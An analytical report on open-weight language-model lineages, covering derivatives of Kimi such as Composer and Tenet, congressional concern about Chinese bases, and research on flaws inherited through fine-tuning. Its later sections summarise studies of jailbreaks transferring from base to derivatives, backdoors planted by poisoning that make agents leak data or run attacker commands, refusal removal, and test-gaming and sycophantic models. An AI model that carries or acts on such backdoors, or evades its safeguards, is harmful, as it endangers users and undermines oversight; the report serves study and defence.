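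The siblings must have changed in similar ways, because random changes would have made them differ from each other more than from the parent. Licences changed in 15 per cent of recorded parent–child pairs, mostly from restrictive to permissive ones, and the stated task changed in 23 per cent. Fine-tuned models listed fewer languages than their parents, and the drift was overwhelmingly towards English. LeCun's examples of Llama models for India and Senegal are real, but they are not typical.

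This weakly suggests that having many builders may not produce many kinds of model, since builders may respond to the same demand in the same way. It is not evidence about how the models fail. A fine-tuned model may still handle Portuguese even if its page no longer mentions the language. Siblings may also have similar pages only because their makers used the same upload software. About 30 per cent of derivatives have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

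Model descriptions also get worse with each generation, and a parent's is on average about twice as long as its child's. This makes it harder to warn people who use a base model's descendants about a flaw in the base, because these descriptions are often the only public record of how a model was made. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that when a model is released without data or code, the original developer's decisions become everyone else's defaults, and that concentrated reuse makes this worse.

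Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same family trees to track one trait, the ability to handle images as well as text. Fine-tuning almost never added it. Of 22,928 models fine-tuned from text generators, only 50, or 0.218 per cent, were labelled as vision-language models. Of the 1,063 fine-tuned vision-language models in the trees, 94.5 per cent had a parent that was already one. The ability entered the population through a few new bases and then spread among their descendants.

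Flaws may not be equally persistent, because adding vision usually means attaching new parts to a model and training them on images, which is much harder than changing its tone or correcting a factual error. Still, Cebrian's result fits the view that fine-tuning is specialisation, in which builders mostly take a model that already does roughly what they want and adjust it.

The descent of these models was also concentrated. Among the fifteen vision-language models with the most fine-tuned descendants, three accounted for 48.9 per cent of the group's descendants. Cebrian also measures concentration by taking the inverse of the sum of the squared shares, which makes the fifteen equivalent to 7.8 parents with equal shares. Grouping them by developer lowers that number to about 4.6, if a compressed Gemma uploaded by Unsloth is counted as Google's.

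Even this grouping may leave some ancestors out. About 60 per cent of vision-language models have no recorded parent, so they look like new bases. Cebrian warns that missing labels inflate this figure, and notes that many vision-language models contain an existing language model. LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, the second most prolific of the fifteen, includes the older model's name in its own, so the connection is public. Closed products built on open bases, such as the coding model Composer, which is built on China's Kimi, have no public model page where the company could name the parent.

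## Composer, Tenet and the choice to build on Kimi

Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026. It did not mention at launch that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. An outside developer found Kimi's name in data that Cursor's servers returned. Particle's *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that one of Cursor's founders acknowledged the omission and promised clearer announcements. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the use as an authorised partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

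Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, disclosed when it introduced Tenet in August that the model was built on Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model. Cursor and Harvey have both published accounts of their training, so outsiders can see what each changed.

### How Cursor made Composer

Cursor considered several open base models, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, all from Chinese companies. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three tests. Kimi did best on programming questions that earlier Composer models had needed to look up, answering 83.2 per cent correctly, against 79.2 for GLM-5 and 68.9 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did best at keeping track of a file through many edits and at predicting Cursor's private code. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

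Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. To add knowledge, Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code, then briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. To check that the knowledge would be useful later, the team gave three versions of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of this training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

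In the main reinforcement learning stage, the model tried each coding task several times in a simulated copy of Cursor, with the same tools that customers' models use. Training then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Cursor added rewards for coding style and clear communication, and penalties for spending too long on easy tasks. Cursor also watched for new unwanted behaviors, such as writing long reasoning in code comments, and sometimes added rewards to correct them.

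This stage could change every weight, but each step changed the model only slightly. Cursor had to keep updating the weights on the machines that generated attempts, so it sent only the differences, which compressed to a few gigabytes, compared with hundreds for a full copy of the model. These small changes can still add up over a long run.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On a public test of bug-fixing in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7 per cent. Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi on that test, but Kimi scored only 65.1 in Cursor's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. With either figure for Kimi, Composer's gain was much larger on CursorBench, which tests the kind of work that Cursor had trained it for.

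These scores put only loose limits on how much the two models' failures overlap. Kimi failed 64 per cent of the CursorBench tasks and Composer failed 38.7 per cent, so Composer clearly solves many tasks that Kimi usually fails. But every task Composer fails could be one that Kimi also fails, in which case both would fail on 38.7 per cent of the tasks. If their failures were independent, the figure would be about 25 per cent. Results for each task would show the actual overlap.

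Cursor put a great deal of computing into these changes. According to Particle, a Cursor vice president said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, from the same Kimi weights, and handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share of the computing at 85 per cent. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* adds that Cursor followed its earlier recipe but did not disclose the additional training data. For Olmo 3, by contrast, pretraining took most of the computing.

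The amount of compute used in further training is a poor measure of a model's independence from its base, though. Reinforcement learning uses much of that compute to generate long attempts, each of which produces little more than a score. If Kimi repeats a false claim about medicine, or has a tendency that appears only in conversations about politics, this would rarely affect the reward on a coding task, so the training would do little to change it.

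### How Harvey made Tenet

Harvey changed less of its base. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with a new architecture and 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2.5. K3 therefore almost certainly comes from a separate pretraining run, which would put Tenet and Composer in different lineages even though Moonshot made both bases.

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* explains that the company left K3's own weights alone and trained an adapter of rank 64. A layer of a model stores its weights in large tables. If W is such a table, with m rows and n columns, the adapter adds a correction made from two much thinner tables:

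W + BA

where B has m rows and 64 columns, and A has 64 rows and n columns. If W had 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it would hold 16.8 million weights, and the adapter would need about 524,000, or 3 per cent as many. The correction can alter every number in W, but only in patterns that 64 columns can express. Harvey applied adapters throughout the network, so the change was broad but constrained.

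The training used about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each had a short request like one a law firm partner might write, a set of client documents, and a list of, on average, 50 things a good answer must contain. The model searched the documents and drafted its work, sometimes over more than a thousand steps. Another model graded the result against the list. The reward rose with the share of items satisfied and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect score.

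Harvey tried several models as the grader and chose Kimi 2.6, an earlier model from Moonshot. A grader tends to miss mistakes it would have made itself, so one from the same developer as K3 could have missed some of K3's errors or even rewarded them. The detailed lists limit this problem because the grader checks for particular facts and conclusions and has less need to work out the law itself.

On held-out tasks from Harvey's own benchmark, Tenet completed almost twice as many assignments perfectly as K3, a rise of nine percentage points. It also improved on other companies' tests of legal work that were not used in the training. On tests of legal knowledge, it scored about the same as K3. For example, its score on the hardest questions in one professional benchmark was 36.8 per cent, compared with 36.0 for K3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fireworks AI, which helped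 with the training, presents the lack of regression as a success. It is a success for a law firm, but it also suggests that Tenet kept most of K3's misconceptions about the law. The two models could have similar average scores and still make different mistakes, but this seems unlikely because the adapter was trained on how to carry out assignments.

A company can also change a product's behaviour without changing the model's weights. On one test of corporate legal work, the unmodified K3's score rose from 58.8 to 67.5 per cent when Harvey used its own harness. Companies that rent a closed model can do this too.

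Harvey is also training models for narrower tasks, which Tenet could use as needed. It uses the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to review large sets of documents and a Qwen model to search a firm's past work. The finished system could combine base models from three developers, but they would do different tasks and would not necessarily correct one another's errors.

### What a free base displaces

Whether Composer and Tenet make the population of models more varied depends on what Cursor and Harvey would have used without Kimi. Suppose twelve products run on three closed models, four on each. If products fail together when they share a model and independently when they don't, the effective number is 3. Someone then releases an open model, and one product from each group moves to it. Each of the four models now has three products, and the effective number is 4.

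Now suppose the three builders who adopted the open model would otherwise have pretrained their own. Without the release there would have been six models, three with three products each and three with one each. The release therefore lowered the effective number of models from 4.8 to 4. The final population is the same in both cases, so a count of derivatives cannot show whether a release added or removed variety.

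Even when builders would otherwise rent a closed model, the benefit disappears if too many of them move to the open one. If nine of the twelve products ended up on the open model and each closed model kept one, the effective number would fall to 1.7. The nine derivatives would differ somewhat, so the actual fall would be smaller.

A builder might also have chosen a different open base. Then the effect depends mainly on which of the two bases is more crowded.

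### What Harvey and Cursor would have done

For Harvey, the evidence points to renting. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that OpenAI backs Harvey and that Harvey designed Tenet to replace OpenAI's models in its product. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that Harvey dropped an earlier fine-tuned legal model when general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic outperformed it, and began sending different tasks to different outside models.

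Harvey could not have pretrained a model like K3. It trained Tenet on about 150 processors for two months, or roughly 9,000 processor-days. The Allen Institute used up to 48,000 processor-days to pretrain Olmo 3, which has about one ninetieth as many weights as K3. Harvey's processors were newer and faster, however.

Tenet therefore probably adds some variety to legal AI, where many firms would otherwise depend on the same few closed models. But it could reduce variety within Harvey's own product if this one Kimi derivative takes over work that used to be divided among several companies' models. Tenet is still a research preview, so it may not have displaced much of that work yet.

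Cursor's case is harder to judge. Sacra's *Cursor builds Composer for fast coding* describes how Cursor began by building on other laboratories' models and later moved to its own. Renting a model was still a good option in March, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 per cent on CursorBench, slightly above Composer 2, though at a higher price. If Moonshot alone had kept its weights closed, however, Cursor would most likely have built on GLM-5 or DeepSeek V3.2, both of which it had already tested, so Kimi's release probably made little difference to the number of base models in use.

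If no strong open model had existed, Cursor might have pretrained its own. By the vice president's figure, it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as had gone into the Kimi base. In principle, that was enough for a pretraining run of the same size, with plenty left over. Cursor would still have needed the data and the expertise, and the product might have been worse. But of the companies discussed here that build on Chinese models, Cursor is the most likely to have started a new lineage if it had not had a free base.

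The figures for American open models should be read with similar care. Most of the large ones that Hugging Face counted from January to July 2026 descend from Chinese models, but the count includes conversions and compressed copies, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining was lost. Somebody who compresses Kimi to fit on cheaper hardware would not otherwise have pretrained a rival, so the upload adds a copy without displacing a new model.

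Some American companies kept pretraining although Chinese weights were free. Nvidia pretrained models and also used Chinese weights, while Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling separately. But a free model can discourage pretraining even by companies that never use it, because they have to compete with its price. baeke.info (2026) reports that in almost every month of 2026 the largest Chinese open release, at between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, was bigger than any American one. A newcomer deciding whether to pretrain a large open model would have to expect competition from such releases.

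All of this assumes that Kimi fails differently from the closed models it replaces. American agencies believe that leading Chinese developers distilled American models on a large scale, and the House Select Committee on China says Moonshot is among the companies publicly implicated. If K3 learned from the outputs of a model that Harvey used to rent, Tenet may share some of that model's failures even though Harvey changed suppliers.

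### The House committees and Chinese bases

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid billions to remove. They consider a model harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which all keep the original's training and behaviour.

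The committees used Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash as examples. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses a customised Qwen model for an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. DoorDash makes serious use of 25 Chinese model families. It told the committees that it could replace most of them almost at once, but that replacing one, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months.

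Anysphere told the committees that it will look into dropping Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but it has announced no decision or timetable. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August, and Faisal (2026) notes in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that the two have since worked together on SpaceX's Grok models. If Cursor moved Composer from Moonshot's Kimi to a Grok base, Composer would start to share flaws with Grok instead, but no lineage would be added, since that requires a new pretraining run.

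The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). They do not propose a general ban. They also want an American open-weight programme and a standard way of recording which models a product contains. Such records would be useful even without the restrictions, because customers could not have known from Cursor's launch announcement that Composer shared a base with other Kimi derivatives.

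One of the committees' examples complicates their point that derivatives keep the original's behaviour. They report that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a new model by Zhipu, a Chinese company, from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. So some dispositions are cheap to change, at least for someone who knows what to look for. An American company has more reason to worry about dispositions nobody has found, which the committees warn ordinary tests may miss.

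Chinese commentators have objected mostly on grounds of cost. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry political and expect it to raise prices for American companies and consumers. Another objection is that banning one country's models might reduce variety. A ban would remove base models from several developers at once, and those who had built on them might crowd onto the few that remained.

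The committees' own findings give this objection some support. They report that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the chairmen accept that American developers do not yet offer an equivalent combination of price, performance and flexibility. If Chinese models were barred, many companies would therefore go back to renting closed ones. In the example of the twelve products, the effective number would fall from 4 back to 3. But if nine of the twelve had already moved to one Chinese base, sending them back to three closed models would raise the effective number from 1.7 to 3. A bar would reduce variety most when builders use many different Chinese bases, and could increase it when nearly all of them use the same one.

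The number of sources a bar would remove also depends on the type of danger. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu pretrain their models separately, so an accidental flaw in one might be absent from the others, and they count as several sources of such flaws. But all of them are subject to the same government. If Beijing ordered Chinese developers to put a hidden tendency into their next models, those models could share it despite being trained separately. Grouping models by country makes sense for that kind of influence, which is the chairmen's main concern, but much less sense for ordinary errors.

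An American programme that pretrained new open models would add base models whether or not Congress restricted the Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill from September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A restriction might help such a programme by guaranteeing it customers. But if the programme produced one good model and every builder forced off a Chinese model adopted it, federal agencies and their contractors would have replaced several foreign base models with one domestic one. Harvey could reuse its 1,750 assignments to train a derivative of the new model, and its competitors could do the same with their own assignments, but they would all start from the same weights.

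## Weaknesses that fine-tuned models inherit from their base

A fine-tuned model inherits a flaw from its base only if the flaw survives fine-tuning. Flaws often do, because fine-tuning usually changes a model less than you would expect from its new behaviour.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

*ZipLLM* (2025), a paper about storing models in less space, compares Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with three models fine-tuned from it, weight by weight. The differences are small and cluster around zero. Mistral models differ far more from Llama. Part of that larger gap exists only because each pretraining run puts a model's units in an arbitrary order.

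*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports how far fine-tuning moved the weights of a multilingual model that makes decisions and doesn't write text. If the weights are treated as the coordinates of a point, the released model lies 1,427 units from zero, and fine-tuning moved it 6.3 units, or 0.44 per cent of that distance. Ten fine-tuned versions were between 6.5 and 7.8 units from one another. Most weights in the sampled layers changed, but by very little.

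Reinforcement learning seems to move weights even less. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares it with fine-tuning on example answers, starting from the same two Qwen models, and finds that reinforcement learning changes them much less. A long and expensive run like Cursor's doesn't necessarily take a model far from its base.

A small change to a model's weights can still change its behaviour, so *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared models' outputs. It used the probability that each model gave to 10,000 texts to calculate how far apart the models' predictions were, with zero meaning identical. The median was 0.40 bits per byte of text for 66 pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned derivative, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of the same type, such as two Llama 2 models, and 2.2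 for random pairs of any type.

Similar average predictions are weak evidence that two models share a base model. Separate pretraining runs of one small model, differing only in their random seed, produced predictions just 0.1 apart. Compressing a model to 8-bit numbers moved its predictions by 0.44, about as much as fine-tuning did.

Some researchers have compared the internal activity of base and fine-tuned models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, and then rebuilds the activity from them. The less accurate the rebuilt activity, the worse the model predicts text. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B base added 0.863 to the base's prediction error and 0.886 to the chat version's, so features learned from the base described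 the chat version almost as well. But in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024), fine-tuning diluted the features of very small models so much that the base and fine-tuned models matched less well than two models trained separately on identical data would.

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) studies one task, judging whether a Windows script is malicious. Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model, uses much the same internal mechanisms for this as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model. Fine-tuning changed which late parts of the network mattered most and made the verdict depend more on certain telltale terms. The paper attributes new vulnerabilities to this training, so a derivative can have flaws beyond those it inherits.

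Builders also usually keep the base's tokenizer. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that some tokens may hardly occur in a model's training data because developers make the tokenizer separately, often from different text. These "glitch" tokens can help people get round a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the weights that represent a token only if the token occurs in the new data, which probably explains why 81 per cent of these weights in *Altair-Nidhogg* stayed exactly the same. A token missing from the pretraining data is therefore likely to remain untrained in successive derivatives.

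### Attacks that carry over from the base

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker who has only the base model can attack its derivatives. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and the Chinese company Baichuan. They trained each one separately on five datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics, which produced 40 derivatives. These still refused nearly all harmful requests that were stated plainly. The researchers then searched, without access to the target derivative, for inputs that made its base comply with harmful requests, and tried those inputs on the derivative.

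Tan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked on both the base and the derivative. Depending on the base, average success ranged from 9 to 40 per cent with a widely used search method and from 63 to 89 per cent with a method they had designed for this situation.

The type of fine-tuning made little difference. The success rate was 66 to 85 per cent when only an adapter was trained on general instructions, and 62 to 83 per cent when all the weights were trained. Further training on human preferences lowered it to between 54 and 76 per cent.

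The inputs usually worked best on models derived from the base that the researchers had used to find them. But many also worked more than 60 per cent of the time on models derived from other bases, so lineage is not the only source of shared weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes that attacks carry over more easily between models that represent the same inputs in similar ways. Fine-tuning tends to preserve these similarities, but separately trained models can have them too. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also finds that shared pretraining is strongly associated with attacks carrying over between systems that detect faked images.

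Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their models lightly, with a single pass through each dataset that took about 45 minutes for the smaller models. Their results apply most directly to the many small derivatives whose makers change little. Training as extensive as Cursor's might remove more of a base model's weaknesses.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input and behave normally otherwise. Researchers plant backdoors to study dispositions that ordinary testing would miss.

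In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models to leak a user's data whenever a trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned these models on thousands of clean examples, as an unsuspecting developer might. The backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time on customer-service tasks and every time on web-browsing tasks. The researchers had poisoned a large share of the original training examples, between a quarter and a half.

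Another experiment applied reinforcement learning to a model trained with only 5 per cent poisoned examples. Three rounds on clean tasks raised the model's success at those tasks from 35 to 45 per cent, but the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The reward depended only on finishing the task, and the trigger never appeared, so the training never penalised the backdoor.

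In these experiments the backdoor entered during fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) called the evidence on backdoors from pretraining inconclusive and suggested that continued clean training might remove some of them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this more directly. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained three models from random weights on text that included a small share of poisoned documents, then turned them into agents with clean post-training.

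The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. After training on example answers, an ordinary-looking trigger made the largest model, with 4 billion weights, run the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0 per cent of test prompts. This success rate was 91.3 per cent after training on preferences and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger, with a success rate of 10.5 per cent by the end of training. On clean inputs the model almost never ran the command, and its scores on standard tests matched those of an unpoisoned model. The ordinary-looking trigger worked better in larger models. Its success rate was 13.1 per cent with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9 per cent with 1.7 billion.

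Not every backdoor lasts this well. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned backdoored Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on clean data over several rounds. Standard backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effect, while one they had designed to last kept more than 99 per cent. It is unclear which result better predicts how long accidental flaws last, because nobody designs them to last but they may come from far more training data than a planted backdoor does.

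### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but the prompts used to generate them all included the same first name. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, it answered in German for 72.0 per cent of prompts containing the name and for none of the others.

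The effect also occurs without one model's outputs passing a trait to another. In a second experiment, the poisoned examples were bird names that have been out of use since the nineteenth century. When the trigger name appeared, a model trained on these examples alone answered unrelated questions like someone from that period 8.1 per cent of the time. Adding examples of current bird names raised this to 71.9 per cent. In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a test when instructed to. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

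Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model cannot tell which one goes with the odd behaviour. It mostly learns to connect the behaviour with the task, so it doesn't show the behaviour in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which makes the trigger the better predictor.

Two builders could thus add the same poisoned dataset to the same base and end up with different models, one apparently harmless and the other with a backdoor. A builder who tests the dataset by itself may find nothing wrong with it. But the researchers mixed clean and poisoned data in a single training run, so their results do not show that clean fine-tuning would activate a dormant backdoor in a base.

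### Three derivatives of one base

An invented example shows how inheritance affects the chance that several models are flawed at once. Suppose a base has a 5 per cent chance of containing some flaw. If it does, each derivative keeps the flaw with probability 80 per cent, whatever happens in the others. If the base is sound, so are its derivatives. Each derivative then has a 4 per cent chance of being flawed, and the chance that three of them all are is

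0.05 × 0.8³ = 0.0256, or 2.56 per cent.

For three independent models with the same individual risk of 4 per cent, it is

0.04³ = 0.000064, or 0.0064 per cent.

The three derivatives are 400 times as likely as three independent models to all have the flaw. The correlation between any two derivatives is 0.79, so by Clemen and Winkler's formula the three count as only about 1.2 independent models. But the chance that at least one model is flawed is lower for the derivatives, at 5.0 per cent compared with 11.5 per cent for the independent models.

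The factor of 400 does not depend on how often derivatives keep the flaw, because that probability is cubed in both calculations and cancels out, leaving 1 / 0.05². If derivatives kept the flaw only 20 per cent of the time, all three would have it with probability 0.04 per cent, compared with 0.0001 per cent for three independent models with the same individual risk. Better fine-tuning would have made the shared flaw 64 times less likely, but using independent models would reduce its probability by another factor of 400. If only 1 per cent of bases had the flaw, the factor would be 10,000.

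The example assumes that the builders' training is unrelated, which may be too optimistic. Laufer and colleagues found that models with the same parent tend to change in similar ways, at least in their descriptions. If the three builders' training were so similar that they all kept the flaw or all removed it, the chance of a shared flaw would rise to 4 per cent.

### What post-training changes easily

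Derivatives keep some traits far more often than others, and refusals are among the easiest to change. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks 3,471 original model repositories whose makers had stripped out refusals, along with 8,164 redistributed copies. It cites an earlier survey by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning with no harmful purpose can bring out harmful behaviour. Two derivatives of the same base can therefore differ greatly in what they refuse.

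Much of this variety does little for safety, because uncensored models have all changed in the same direction. Their production is also concentrated, with 5 per cent of producers accounting for 60 per cent of the models, according to Sokhansanj.

Removing refusals can have side effects that depend on the base. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared Gemma and Qwen models with versions edited to remove refusals. The test covered 10,800 attempts at decisions that the original models never refused to make, so any difference had to be a side effect. The same edit made Gemma less confident in its decisions and Qwen more confident. Making identical changes to different bases may therefore produce models that differ in new ways.

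Fine-tuning seems to change a model's behavior more easily than its knowledge. Casper and colleagues review attempts to make models safer by filtering their pretraining text. Leaving out a whole field of science can keep a model ignorant of it even after later fine-tuning on a modest amount of that material. Filtering does not give the same lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Derivatives of one base are therefore more likely to differ in tone and refusals than in what they know or get wrong.

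### Repairing weights after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI responded by restoring the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month and that OpenAI cannot recall. However, the faulty GPT-4o update had reached users as quickly as the fix did.

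A hosting site can remove a flawed open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such removal as a significant barrier to casual misuse. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone adopt it and often does not know whom to warn. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes fingerprints that developers can embed in a model to trace its derivatives, but these are harder to maintain once other people can change the weights.

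Existing derivatives need their own repairs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch to restore safety that fine-tuning has eroded, which operators can add to a derivative without further training. Its survey found about 2,700 derivatives of just four small base models. Such a patch would protect only the derivatives whose operators heard about it and applied it.

As a precaution, Tan and colleagues suggest that builders secretly rearrange and rescale the base's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged. On derivatives of four bases, this reduced the success rate of the researchers' own attack from 67–89 per cent to 18–31 per cent. The result is puzzling, because a model with the same outputs should start with the same weaknesses, and other researchers need to confirm it.

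Anyone can search open weights for flaws, which helps with repair. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a fixed procedure recovered the hidden trigger from the weights in all fourteen runs with an ordinary backdoor. Those backdoors were introduced during fine-tuning, however, and the procedure may work less well on one that has been in the base model since pretraining. Other detection methods are less reliable. One that Boisvert and colleagues tried caught every triggered attack but also flagged at least 97 per cent of harmless tasks.

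Finding a flaw in one model is more useful when other models share its base. In the example of the three derivatives, anyone who finds the flaw in one can infer an 80 per cent chance that each of the others has it, compared with 4 per cent if the models were independent. Attackers can make the same inference. A closed provider can repair its model before announcing a flaw, but the developer of an open base has to tell builders about it while many derivatives are still vulnerable.

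## DeepSeek-R1 and the reproductions of its recipe

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that described how the company had trained the model to reason at length, mainly by rewarding answers that a program could check. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs.

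Applying the DeepSeek-R1 recipe to a Qwen model produces another Qwen derivative, so the recipe can spread across many lineages without starting a new one.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models even though DeepSeek pretrained it separately.

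DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning it on worked examples. The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and rewarded correct results. The model received a second reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use another model as a judge at this stage, because it had found that long training tends to produce answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

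The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each answer against other answers to the same question. R1-Zero produced 16 answers per question. An answer with reward r gets the score

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their scores. If 12 of the 16 were correct, a correct answer would score only +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. If all 16 were correct, or all wrong, no answer would differ from the mean and the question would have no effect. A hard question is therefore useful only if the model already gets it right sometimes, so the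 results depend heavily on the base model.

GRPO also limits how much one round of training can change the probability of an answer, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not permanently keep R1-Zero close to its base model.

Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning on checkable questions, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. After that, it had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and fine-tuned on these together with examples of writing and other general tasks. *Reinforcement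 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the total at about 800,000 examples. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, to limit the model's chances to exploit them.

The extra training stages changed how R1 responded far more than what it knew. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to everyday requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7 per cent and R1 scored 87.6. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they scored 30.3 and 30.1. Models with similar scores can still make different mistakes, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence on fine-tuning.

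### One teacher and two base families

The six distilled models are close to a natural experiment, because all learned from R1 but started from two families of base models. Four started from Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and two from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. A new trait that appears in both families probably came from R1, while a difference between the families probably came from the base models. The comparison is rough because no Qwen model in the set is the same size as a Llama model.

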